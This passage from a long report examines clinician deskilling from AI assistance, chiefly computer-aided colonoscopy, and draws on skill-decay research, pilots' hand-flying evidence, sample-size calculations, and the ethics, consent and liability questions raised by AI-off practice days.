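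The article says only that unaided practice "should be considered" and gives no number of cases or hours. Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as 'autopilot' risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026), which draws on the press release, turns this into a recommendation that institutions "set minimum unaided practice requirements" and describes the simulator training as mandatory. Neither is in the article itself.

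The article argues by analogy and reports no new data. Its evidence that clinicians lose skills to AI includes the Polish colonoscopy result but not the Japanese one. The analogy is weakest for the newest tools, as Ong and colleagues partly acknowledge. An automatic landing system has published limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and gives standard alerts, whereas a language model can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. When pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, their rule is to reduce it step by step until they do. A doctor can't easily follow that rule if nothing signals that the AI has gone wrong.

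One of the article's more practical ideas is to track how often clinicians agree with the AI, as a sign of overreliance. High agreement is ambiguous, because two good readers will also agree most of the time. The figure would be much more useful if clinicians recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. If a doctor's first answers match the AI's in 80% of cases and the final answers match in 98%, the doctor has switched to the AI's answer in nine out of ten disagreements. A hospital could then check how many of those changes were correct.

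### What hospitals do now

The safeguards US hospitals have publicly described are mostly controls on the software. Banner Health reviews every AI tool before trainees can use it (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). Parkview Health is among the health systems that design an off-switch before launching a tool (Bruce, 2026, *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*). An off-switch makes AI-off days and outage rehearsals possible, but it doesn't ensure that staff practise without the tool. *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that some systems teach nurses AI literacy or have committees that check tools for bias before launch, but calls these efforts inconsistent.

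Diaz reported in October that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills. "Safeguards" could mean anything from a training module to a fixed quota of unaided cases, so the report isn't evidence that sessions without AI have become normal practice.

Other leaders are still asking questions. Poon told the New York summit that part of his job is working out which skills clinicians need to retain, but that is an intention rather than a rule. Teachers have gone further on their own initiative. AAMC reports that Rohini Ganjoo at George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed, and that Youngjin Cho at the University of Georgia has written guidance telling students to use their brains first and check AI second. The UK's retinopathy programme has the firmest arrangement of these, because it regularly tests everyone who grades images.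 It was already testing its graders in 2015 to check quality and consistency.

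## How often, how long, and how to tell whether it works

No one has established how often or for how long people should work without AI. The letters that Budzyń and colleagues answered don't specify an amount, and neither do Ong and colleagues. None of the colonoscopy studies compared doctors who did more unaided work with doctors who did less. A hospital choosing between a day a month and an hour a week has to rely on research into how people forget skills and on the experience of airlines, which have worried about a similar problem for decades.

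### How fast unused skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. On average, their accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and their speed by 0.06. On a test where trained people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, accuracy would fall by 0.8 points a month. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

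*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), an earlier version of the analysis, estimates from a fitted line that people keep 68% of their gain in accuracy after three months, 52% after six months and 20% after a year.

Both analyses cover only skills with a physical component, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. Tatel excluded tests of whether people could recognise a right answer, a task that makes up much of the work clinicians and analysts now share with AI. Mental skills probably fade faster than physical ones. A 1998 meta-analysis led by Winfred Arthur, which Tatel partly replicated, and the analysis in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* both found more decay on cognitive tasks.

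But Tatel also found that people kept complex skills better than simple ones, and real-world skills better than artificial laboratory tasks. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025) report one experiment in which people's performance on a complex command simulation fell by only 0.11 standard deviations after eight weeks away. They warn that such skills may look durable partly because a long test gives people time to relearn. A hospital can reasonably expect diagnostic skill to fade over months, but it can't get a precise rate from any of these curves.

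### Skills also come back quickly

Occasional practice seems to slow the loss of skill a lot. Tatel found that accuracy fell by 0.06 standard deviations less per month in studies where people had some chance to use the skill between training and testing, compared with an average monthly loss of 0.08. Only a tenth of the accuracy results came from such studies, though, and there was no clear benefit for speed.

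People also relearn an old skill much faster than they learned it. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, quotes a master's thesis in which pilots regained "up to 75 percent" of their proficiency after as little as five minutes' practice. If something similar is true of reading scans, a refresher could be short.

Quick relearning is less reassuring when the first few minutes matter. Tatel gives the example of resuscitation, where a rusty rescuer may soon improve but the patient's survival can depend on the first compressions. Quick relearning also distorts measurement. In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), 150 people returned to four tasks, including simulated air traffic control, after a month away. Different ways of measuring and analysing their performance gave biased estimates of how much skill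 they had lost, especially when they were relearning during the test. A doctor's average over a whole day without AI could therefore look fine even if the first hour was poor, so the first few cases should have a separate score.

People generally remember more when they spread practice out, so four separate hours are probably better than one half-day. What they practice also matters. Arthur and colleagues trained 81 people to respond to a simulated oil-rig disaster, both alone and in teams of three where each person had one role. After an average of 73 days away, teams lost the most skill when they went straight into a team mission. They lost less if each member first did a mission of up to ten minutes alone, handling every role. A little team practice did not similarly protect individual performance.

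That is roughly similar to working with AI, where a person who handles only part of a task gets little practice at the rest. But the partners in this experiment were people who had to talk to each other, so it is only weak evidence about working with AI.

### A worked example of decay and relearning

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a doctor who does no unaided work loses 5% of the original training gain each month, close to Tatel's average for accuracy. Each AI-off session restores a fixed share of whatever is missing. After enough sessions the doctor reaches a steady cycle, in which each session gives back exactly what the doctor has lost since the previous one:

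loss just before a session = (monthly loss × months between sessions) / share restored

| Time between sessions | Loss before / after a session that restores 50% | Loss before / after a session that restores 75% |
|---|---:|---:|
| One week | 2% / 1% | 2% / 0.4% |
| One month | 10% / 5% | 7% / 2% |
| Three months | 30% / 15% | 20% / 5% |
| Six months | 60% / 30% | 40% / 10% |

Holding sessions twice as often halves the skill loss before each one, while raising the share of lost skill that each session restores from 50% to 75% reduces that loss by only a third. If most relearning happens in the first few minutes, short, frequent sessions are the better use of staff time, although someone has to set up and mark each one.

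If a mental skill fades twice as fast, every figure in the table doubles, up to a maximum of the whole gain. But the example assumes that doctors get no practice while the AI is on, which is too pessimistic for most jobs. It also leaves out changes in habit, such as searching less carefully when the AI is on.

### What happened to pilots' skills

Airline pilots resemble clinicians who use AI every day, because they keep working while automation does most of the flying. According to RASG-PA, pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight.

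In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate, and the type of fleet predicted accuracy better than any other factor. Rank alone doesn't explain this, since RASG-PA quotes the researchers as saying that long-haul first officers generally had more difficulty than short-haul ones. However, the pilots were not randomly assigned to their fleets, and the two fleets flew different aircraft.

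A smaller study of pilots at the two extremes of recent practice gives a better idea of how much practice they need. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. Seven captains (26%) strayed outside the licensing limits during a hand-flown approach, compared with two first officers (7%), even though the captains had over four times as many career flying hours.

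With only nine failures in all, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But the captains' average deviations from the ideal path were more than twice as large as the other pilots', which establishes that the two groups performed differently. The captains were also 20 years older and flying a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

Both groups had four simulator sessions a year. These apparently didn't make up for a lack of everyday flying, although the captains' last two sessions had dealt more with decisions than with handling the aircraft. The result is discouraging for a hospital that plans one simulation day a quarter.

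Which skills pilots lose matters as much as how quickly they lose them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the 16 airline pilots mentioned earlier, whose handling skills had lasted better than their mental ones. Only two said they ever practised with all the main flight automation off. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and only one completed the test of that skill without a significant error. When the researchers made every airspeed reading false, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times.

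Pilots who had practised spotting odd instrument readings in their regular training did no better at this. Casner and colleagues suggest airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. This is a reason to spend AI-off sessions on judgement and to change the cases often.

In a study of 16 pilots, those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). People might therefore preserve some skill by following along closely while the automation works, without switching it off. This is only a possibility, because the study was small and did not test attention experimentally. The researchers also doubt that people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

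Pilots can't be relied on to notice when their own manual flying skills are poor. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, tested 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres without automation and found them below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots in Gillen's research had rated their skills higher than their performance justified.

### Regulators encourage hand-flying but rarely set hours

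The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants airlines to encourage hand-flying, but it advises against quotas unless scientific evidence supports them. Its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) gives "at least 10 hrs. /month" as an example of a rule to avoid without such evidence. *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats the advice and specifies that the evidence should be "validated". It also recommends that pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, with the captain deciding case by case whether conditions are suitable. None of this guidance is legally binding.

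US rules require airline pilots to train on some manoeuvres by hand, such as recovering from a stall or landing on instruments after an engine failure. The rules also limit how long pilots can go without flying. Casner and colleagues explain that the limit is almost two years for flying by sight without passengers, but only six months for flying on instruments. The stricter limit reflects research from 1971, in which pilots' mental skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying but their handling skills had mostly survived.

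The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) doesn't set hours either. Its non-mandatory bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), is more cautious than the American guidance about practising on commercial flights. It recommends that airlines choose suitable conditions, track how far flights deviate from their usual precision, and adjust their policies accordingly. Some European airlines encourage pilots to disconnect the automation whenever possible below a certain altitude, while others require full automation for everything except take-off and landing.

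Ophthalmology Times compared minimum unaided practice for doctors to "mandated manual-flying proficiency checks". The comparison supports testing doctors better than it supports setting them a practice quota, because regulators require pilots to show that they can fly by hand but mostly let airlines and captains decide how much they practice.

Aviation also shows how monitoring can discourage practice. In a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines, reported in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), some respondents described pilots who avoid flying by hand because they fear that the flight-data system will flag their deviations. Respondents were divided on whether some hand-flying should be mandatory. RASG-PA recommends that airlines tolerate more variation from pilots who are practising. If a hospital scores every AI-off session and sends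 the results to doctors' managers, doctors could avoid the sessions for the same reason. It would do better to keep most sessions for practice and announce tests separately.

### A schedule or a trigger

A fixed schedule is simple, but it wastes the time of people who already do plenty of unaided work. Aviation has partly moved away from fixed training hours. Under the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), airlines replace programmed hours with proficiency-based training and assessment.

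A hospital could copy this by giving extra sessions to anyone whose unaided performance falls. This worked in the gauge-monitoring experiment, but a hospital that measured performance by adenoma detection would often wait years before a fall triggered extra sessions.

Recent practice is a much easier trigger to use, because the hospital only has to count cases. It could offer a session to anyone who has read fewer than, say, 20 scans unaided in the past month. The number would be arbitrary, but studies of pilots support the principle well, since they found that recent flying mattered more than career experience. The rule would also spare doctors who work part of the week somewhere without the software. A low score on a test with known answers could then trigger further practice.

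### Why one doctor's results reveal so little

Detecting a decline takes a very large number of patients, even in colonoscopy, which should be one of the easier places to do it. Budzyń and colleagues call colonoscopy an ideal model for such research because it has robust measures that matter to patients.

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 28.4% to 22.4%, the drop in the Polish study. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of unaided colonoscopies it needs in each period is:

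*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1−*p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁) + *p*₂(1−*p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.284, *p*₂ is 0.224 and *p̄* is their average, 0.254. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The two terms in the square brackets come to 1.207 and 0.516, which add up to 1.723.
2. Squaring that gives 2.97.
3. Dividing by 0.06², or 0.0036, gives about 825.

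The hospital therefore needs about 825 unaided colonoscopies before introducing the AI and another 825 afterwards, which is more than many doctors do in a year even if they never switch the AI on. The last column below is for a doctor who does eight unaided colonoscopies a month, all on one AI-off day.

| ADR falls from 28.4% to | Unaided colonoscopies needed in each period | Years to collect them at 96 a year |
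|---|---:|---:|
| 25.4% | 3,430 | 36 |
| 22.4% | 825 | 9 |
| 18.4% | 280 | 3 |
| 14.2% | 130 | 1.4 |

A monthly AI-off day could reveal within a couple of years that a doctor's detection rate had halved, but it would be unlikely to reveal a smaller drop. Even after pooling 19 doctors at four centres, the Polish researchers had, by the same method, only about a 75% chance of detecting the drop they reported.

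Showing that AI-off sessions help is even harder. If doctors without the sessions fell to 22.4% and the sessions prevented half of that fall, the hospital would be comparing 22.4% with 25.4%, which would require about 3,170 unaided colonoscopies in each group. The true number would probably be higher, because results from patients seen by the same doctor aren't fully independent.

### Pooling, running charts and test sets

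A hospital can collect enough cases sooner by pooling results from several doctors. Ten endoscopists who each do eight unaided colonoscopies a month would collect 825 in a little over ten months. But the pooled result measures the whole department, and the average could hide one doctor's steep decline. The mix of doctors and patients also has to stay similar, or the hospital has to adjust for changes, which was difficult in both Poland and Norway.

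Counting every adenoma would also help, because ADR treats a patient with five adenomas the same as a patient with one. Similarly, the pilots' exact deviations showed a difference that their pass-or-fail results did not clearly show.

The kind of cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart used for the Japanese doctors in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* also lets a hospital look for trouble after every case. A hospital can turn it into an alarm by weighting each result according to how strongly it suggests that the rate has fallen. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the rules would be:

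- A colonoscopy that finds no adenoma adds ln(0.776/0.716), or 0.08.
- A colonoscopy that finds one adds ln(0.224/0.284), which is −0.24.
- The total never goes below zero, so a good spell can't hide a later decline.
- The alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen limit, such as 3.

With that limit, a standard approximation gives an average of roughly 240 colonoscopies between a real fall in the rate and the alarm, and one false alarm about every 1,900 colonoscopies if the rate stays the same. A lower limit would catch declines sooner but raise more false alarms. The 240 figure is lower than 825 because the chart treats the old rate as known, and because 240 is an average, so many real declines would take longer to detect.

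At eight unaided colonoscopies a month, a doctor would still need two and a half years to complete 240. A department watching 20 doctors would also get about one false alarm a year, so an alarm should lead to a closer look and not to a penalty. The chart doesn't show whether a doctor is performing worse or seeing healthier patients.

Test sets with known answers are much more efficient, because the hospital can choose how many cases contain something to find. In the Polish study, doctors' ADR fell by about a fifth. Suppose the share of adenomas a doctor spotted in a set of video clips fell by the same proportion, from 80% to 63%. By the same formula, the hospital would need only about 110 clips containing an adenoma in each test. It would also need some clips without one, to identify doctors who report polyps that aren't there, but a doctor could watch the whole set in an afternoon.

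The hospital needs two sets of cases of equal difficulty, because people would remember striking cases from a reused set. Half of the doctors should take set A first and the other half set B, so that an easier set isn't mistaken for a change in skill. Doctors should get no feedback until the end, or the test will measure relearning.

Even a well-designed set covers only part of the job. An endoscopist watching a clip doesn't steer the camera or decide how long to look behind a fold. Practicing on the test can also raise scores without improving anything else. The FAA similarly warns that well-known hand-flying exercises may not measure a pilot's skill outside those exercises, and it recommends adding unexpected scenarios.

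Test sets would at least make it practical to compare different amounts of unaided practice. Researchers could randomly assign doctors who use AI every day to a weekly unaided hour, a monthly one or none, and test everyone unaided at the start and after six and twelve months. They would also need to test the doctors with AI, including on cases the AI gets wrong.

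## Is it fair to patients to switch off an AI that helps them?

A patient who has a colonoscopy on a day when the AI is switched off may go home with an adenoma that the software would have marked. The doctor's later patients may benefit, if working without AI keeps the doctor's skills up for times when the software is missing or mistaken. When correspondents asked whether withholding AI might disadvantage patients, Budzyń and colleagues replied that randomised trials had found a benefit from the software but many observational studies had not. The first step is therefore to establish how much a patient loses when the software is off.

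### How much the software helps

In pooled trials, computer-aided detection (CADe) raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that found a gain of 8.1 points. A later analysis of 44 trials found a rise from 36.7% to 44.7%, according to *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. But Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) warn in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* that doctors in such trials may have performed differently because they knew they were being observed.

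The largest randomised test in routine practice found a smaller benefit. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected US Veterans Health Administration facilities that received CADe with 97 that did not, over more than 334,000 colonoscopies. ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference in change of about 4.9 percentage points.

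That is the effect of having the software available, and doctors could leave it off. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that about three-quarters of 124 doctors surveyed said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. If doctors used it in 80% of colonoscopies overall, the gain when it was on would be about 6 points.

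Some studies found no gain. In a three-month trial at Stanford, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when using the software and 41.8% when not, and the unit did not keep it. Zhou, who works there, gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.83 to 1.56. That range includes the Veterans study's 1.22, so the two results don't really conflict. *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes an international trial at expert centres that also found no significant improvement, in patients with an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer.

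None of these figures measures exactly what a patient loses on an AI-off day. The Veterans study compared facilities that had the software with facilities that didn't, whereas a patient on an AI-off day sees a doctor who normally uses it and may have become worse at working without it. If such deskilling has inflated the benefit measured in trials, as the Polish researchers suggest, the inflated figure is still the relevant one, because the patient's alternative is the same doctor with the software on. The Polish data allow this comparison directly, and the detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher on AI days than on AI-off days (95% confidence interval about −1.5 to 7.5, calculated from the counts).

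### From adenomas to cancers

Finding more adenomas helps patients only if some of them would have become cancer, and the extra ones CADe finds are mostly small. In the 44 trials, doctors found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients with the software and 11.5% without it. In the Veterans study, the software did not improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, which are harder to spot. A clinical expert advising England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) on *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) said that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm turn into cancer.

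No trial has followed patients long enough to count cancers. A simulation described in the European statement estimated that, over ten years, CADe would reduce bowel cancers from 82 to 71 per 10,000 patients and deaths from 15 to 13, but would put 635 more patients per 10,000 under surveillance, with repeat colonoscopies. The simulation relies on studies in which patients of doctors with higher detection rates later had fewer cancers. NICE's experts doubted that this link applies to AI. Those doctors probably found more because they exposed more of the bowel wall, while the software can only mark what the camera shows.

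A US analysis of health records suggests a much larger benefit. Patients who had AI-assisted colonoscopies got cancer before their next scheduled examination at nearly half the earlier rate, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026). But the analysis compared them with earlier practice, so other improvements in colonoscopy could explain some of the difference.

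### What guideline bodies recommend

| Body | Date | Position on CADe |
|---|---|---|
| European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy | Vote in December 2024 | Weak recommendation for it in screening and surveillance; none for patients with symptoms |
| *BMJ* guideline panel | March 2025 | Weak recommendation against routine use |
| American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) | 2025 | No recommendation for or against |
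| NICE | March 2026 | Hospitals may use six named tools for four years while the companies gather evidence; research only for patients with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome |

The European panel and the panel behind *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025) used the same trials and simulation but reached opposite conclusions. The European panel voted 13 to 6 in favour of computer-aided detection because it believed that most well-informed patients would want even a small chance of avoiding cancer. The other panel gave more weight to the extra colonoscopies. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* cites the very low certainty of the evidence on cancer and deaths.

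All four positions predate the Veterans results, published in June 2026. The Veterans Health Administration decided to buy CADe for all its facilities because of those results. But the results do little to resolve the panels' disagreement, since the study couldn't show whether the extra adenomas were dangerous.

### Weighing the loss against the gain

Suppose a hospital does 1,000 colonoscopies, 100 of them without AI so that its doctors can practise. The second column below gives the number of patients in whom the doctor would find no adenoma but would have found at least one with AI. The other columns show two ways practice could make up for these missed findings.

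| Benefit of CADe | Patients with an adenoma missed | Share of colonoscopies in which the AI would have to be absent anyway | Or rise in detection needed in the 900 aided colonoscopies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8.1 points (pooled trials) | 8 | 14% | 0.9 points |
| 4.9 points (Veterans study) | 5 | 8% | 0.5 points |
| 2.9 points (Poland) | 3 | 5% | 0.3 points |

The risk to any one patient is small. On the simulation's figures, the hospital would cause about one extra cancer for every 900 unaided colonoscopies and one extra death for every 5,000. About 6 of the 100 patients would also avoid surveillance. But even a small risk needs some benefit to justify it, and retained skill can help later patients only when the AI is unavailable, flags nothing or is wrong.

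The third column assumes that, when the AI is absent, practice prevents the whole six-point drop seen in Poland. That is generous, since the doctors there got worse despite working unaided nearly half the time. If the software were down for 1% of colonoscopies, the retained skill would help 0.6 patients in 1,000, while 3 to 8 would lose out because of the AI-off days. On the Veterans figure, the gain would equal the loss only if the software were down for 8% of colonoscopies, and a doctor without it that often would already do nearly as much unaided work as the AI-off days provide. The same is roughly true of doctors who split their week between clinics with and without CADe, and of those who often see patients for whom NICE advises against using it outside research.

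Practice without AI could be more useful before a long interruption in its use. A hospital might end its contract, as the Stanford unit in effect did, or NICE might withdraw its guidance after the four years. Doctors would then do every colonoscopy without AI while they readjusted. However, the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after such a change.

A much more common problem is that the software fails to mark a lesion. In trials where patients had two colonoscopies in a row, the first missed 16% of adenomas with CADe and 35% without it. Some of that 16% never appeared on camera, and doctors must have dismissed some that the software marked. A more watchful doctor might have caught the rest. If AI-off days made doctors more watchful once the software was back on, aided detection would need to rise by only about half a percentage point to make up for the detections lost on those days,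 based on the Veterans figure.

So the case for AI-off days with real patients depends mainly on an improvement in aided performance that nobody has demonstrated. Demonstrating it would be very hard, because at the Veterans' detection rates a study would need about 130,000 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of half a percentage point.

The AI can also mark harmless tissue by mistake. Half of the surveyed Veterans endoscopists thought it did this too often. But they removed harmless tissue at about the same rate as doctors without the software, so they evidently ignored most false alarms.

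### Does uncertainty make it fair?

Doctors may randomly assign patients to one of two treatments when experts disagree about which is better, a condition ethicists call equipoise. One panel favours CADe, one opposes it and one is undecided, so a colonoscopy without it is hardly substandard care. This is currently the best defence of AI-off days, but it has limits.

The disagreement is about whether CADe reduces cancer, and there is much less doubt that it helps doctors find more adenomas. A hospital that tells patients it bought CADe to improve their care also can't easily claim to be unsure of its benefit when it switches the software off. Equipoise normally justifies a trial, where the patients who get the worse treatment at least help to establish which one it was. An AI-off day held only for practice doesn't provide that evidence unless the hospital records and compares the results.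 Calafiore reports that a large European trial now under way should show whether CADe reduces bowel cancer and deaths. If it does, hospitals will no longer be able to use uncertainty to defend switching it off during colonoscopies. That defence never covered medical AI in general, because each tool has its own evidence.

### The analogy with trainees

Patients treated by trainees already bear some risk for the sake of later patients, because if trainees never treated anyone, there would eventually be no experienced doctors. Patients seen on an AI-off day also bear some risk for later patients, but probably less, since their doctor may have done thousands of colonoscopies.

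AI-off days are harder to justify than letting trainees treat patients. A trainee usually has a supervisor who can step in, whereas on an ordinary AI-off day nobody catches what the doctor misses. Trainees also have to treat real patients at some point, because no simulator teaches the whole job, but an experienced endoscopist who only needs practice at spotting polyps can get it from recordings. And supervised practice clearly turns novices into competent doctors, while no trial has shown that AI-off days preserve skill. The comparison with training would justify modestly worse care if AI-off days worked and had no harmless substitute.

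### Consent and the Polish waiver

The Polish centres in ACCEPT, the trial that switched the software on and off, did not ask patients for consent. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the trial had a waiver there because the software was an approved, minimally invasive device already in routine use, the trial aimed to improve the quality of cancer screening, and it studied how a health service puts a tool into practice.

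The trial was about screening, but the software was switched on or off for the whole day, so this also affected the patients in the deskilling study, who had come for diagnostic colonoscopies. The researchers considered this ethically acceptable because colonoscopies with and without AI were both part of routine care. In the three months they analysed, 648 patients were examined without the software after it was introduced. If having it on raised the detection rate by 2.9 percentage points, about 19 more of them would have had an adenoma found, though the true number could be zero.

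The waiver seems reasonable for that trial. In late 2021 the software was new to these centres, so patients on AI-off days got the care everyone had received a few weeks earlier. But its grounds are harder to apply to a hospital that normally has CADe on and switches it off to train staff. We can't judge the harm of withholding a device from the fact that it is safe to use. A practice day isn't a study of how to introduce a tool, and it improves screening only indirectly, if at all. The point about routine care applies best, as long as the guidelines stay divided.

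Asking patients for consent is also feasible. King's College Hospital's *Nationwide Study of Artificial Intelligence in Adenoma Detection for Colonoscopy* measures detection in the UK before, during and after the use of CADe. It planned to enrol 4,000 people and excludes anyone unable to give informed written consent.

The guidelines give patients a say. The European statement notes that a weak recommendation usually implies a shared decision between patient and clinician, and the *BMJ* panel says that individual decisions may be appropriate where CADe is available. A hospital that follows either one can't consistently switch the software off on a schedule that it hides from patients. At a minimum, it could say in the appointment letter that its doctors work without the software on some days, explain why, and offer another date to anyone who objects. NICE already tells the public that their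 healthcare professional may use AI during a colonoscopy, so some patients will assume it is on.

The letter should give figures rather than rely on what doctors tell patients on the day. Calafiore reports that 40% of respondents in the Veterans survey thought the software had made no difference to their detection rate, although it had improved detection at every level of skill.

### Who bears the loss

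A lottery of dates, like the Polish one, gives every patient the same chance of an unaided examination. Choosing days for convenience could be unfair, because if AI-off days always fell on the quietest weekday, or at the clinic with the fewest complaints, the same kinds of patient would keep losing out. Letting people switch dates causes a milder version of this problem, because those who read the letter closely and can rearrange their work will tend to get the AI. Consent is probably important enough to justify this, but a hospital then shouldn't treat results from AI-off days as an unbiased measurement.

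Even if all patients are equally likely to have an unaided examination, some stand to lose more from it than others. In the Veterans study, CADe helped older patients somewhat more than younger ones. A missed adenoma also matters more to someone whose next colonoscopy is many years away. A hospital could reduce the unfairness by recording who had an unaided examination and making sure their next one is aided.

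### Liability if AI becomes the standard of care

A negligence claim generally depends on whether a doctor's care fell below what competent colleagues would have provided. Leaving CADe off is easy to defend by that standard today. The AGA states that clinicians "should not feel obligated to use CADe", and the *BMJ* panel advises against using it routinely.

This protection could weaken quickly, because working without CADe will look less like normal practice as more hospitals adopt it. The AGA encourages doctors to start using the software as it improves, and plans to update its guideline within one or two years. The Veterans Health Administration, which performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, now has CADe.

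A hospital that switches off software it owns may also be more exposed to legal claims than one that never bought any. It would have to explain why it withheld an available safeguard, and giving the doctor practice benefits someone other than that patient. The patient would still have to show that the AI would have made a difference. That would normally be difficult, but if the hospital had kept a video of the examination, an expert could run the software on it and see whether it drew a box. Written consent and a published policy would help the hospital's defence, as would evidence that the sessions work, but the hospital could not currently produce that evidence.

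### Ways to avoid the conflict

Clinicians can practise without AI on recorded or simulated cases, so no patient has to go without its help. These cases should be the default for practice at recognising polyps, and a hospital should have to explain why they aren't enough before it switches off the AI for live patients.

Limiting AI-off work to low-risk patients would reduce the harm but not eliminate it. In the Polish study, doctors working unaided found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60 and 35.6% of those aged 60 or over. If CADe raises detection by about a fifth in both groups, as in the pooled trials, switching it off would leave adenomas undetected in about 3 more patients per 100 in the younger group and 7 or 8 more in the older one. But doctors would also see fewer than half as many patients with adenomas in the younger group as in the older one, so they would get less practice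 finding them.

A patient's risk of bowel cancer also doesn't reliably predict whether the software will help. In a Taiwanese trial reported in Focus Taiwan's *AI helps colonoscopies detect more lesions in high-risk patients* (2026), CADe helped doctors detect more adenomas in people at high risk, but the trial in Lynch syndrome found no significant gain. In England, patients with Lynch syndrome or inflammatory bowel disease will mostly have unaided colonoscopies anyway under NICE's guidance, so doctors can get some unaided practice from these procedures without withholding anything that NICE recommends. These patients' bowels may look different from other patients', though, so the practice may not fully carry over.

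A more promising idea is to leave the AI running but hide its marks:

1. The endoscopist inspects a section of bowel without seeing any boxes.
2. The software records each spot that it would have marked.
3. At the end of the section, a nurse or a second screen reports any spots that the endoscopist passed over.
4. The endoscopist goes back to look at them before moving on.

The patient would keep most of the software's benefit. The doctor would get immediate feedback on missed lesions, which ordinary AI-off days lack, and the hospital would learn what the doctor finds without help. The software has to report missed lesions while the camera is still inside, because a lesion reported an hour later could require a second colonoscopy. Going back to look would take extra time, some of it spent on false alarms, and a small polyp can be hard to find again.

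This arrangement seems technically feasible. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes software that reviews footage of a colonoscopy and scores how well the doctor performed it. But scoring a procedure is easier than telling the doctor in time where to look again. Doctors who know a report is coming may also search less carefully, as volunteers did in the mammogram experiment. A department could check for this by comparing what its doctors find before each report with what they find on ordinary AI-off days, if the patients on those days have agreed to go without the software.

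## Should trainees prove themselves unaided before they get AI?

A day without AI is meant to help an experienced doctor keep a skill that a trainee hasn't acquired yet. Some educators therefore want trainees to show that they can work alone before they rely on AI. A competence gate would enforce this by withholding the tool until the trainee passed an unaided test. It might prevent never-skilling, but it would also deny help to the least experienced doctors. One small Polish study also suggests that people who learn with AI end up better at working without it.

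### How a gate would work

A training programme would first have to decide which skill to test. In colonoscopy, trainees learn to steer the camera, expose the bowel wall and recognise polyps. Computer-aided detection (CADe) helps only with recognition, so requiring good camera handling before trainees use CADe makes sense however AI affects learning. Whether they should also have to prove they can find polyps without CADe is more debatable.

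Trainees who use software that suggests diagnoses or treatments may not learn to produce an answer from scratch. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a hypothetical resident, a doctor in specialist training, whose AI immediately classifies a complex fracture and recommends how to fix it. The resident may become very good at checking plans without learning to make one. A multiple-choice test would miss this problem, so the test for access to AI should require trainees to write a plan before they see any options.

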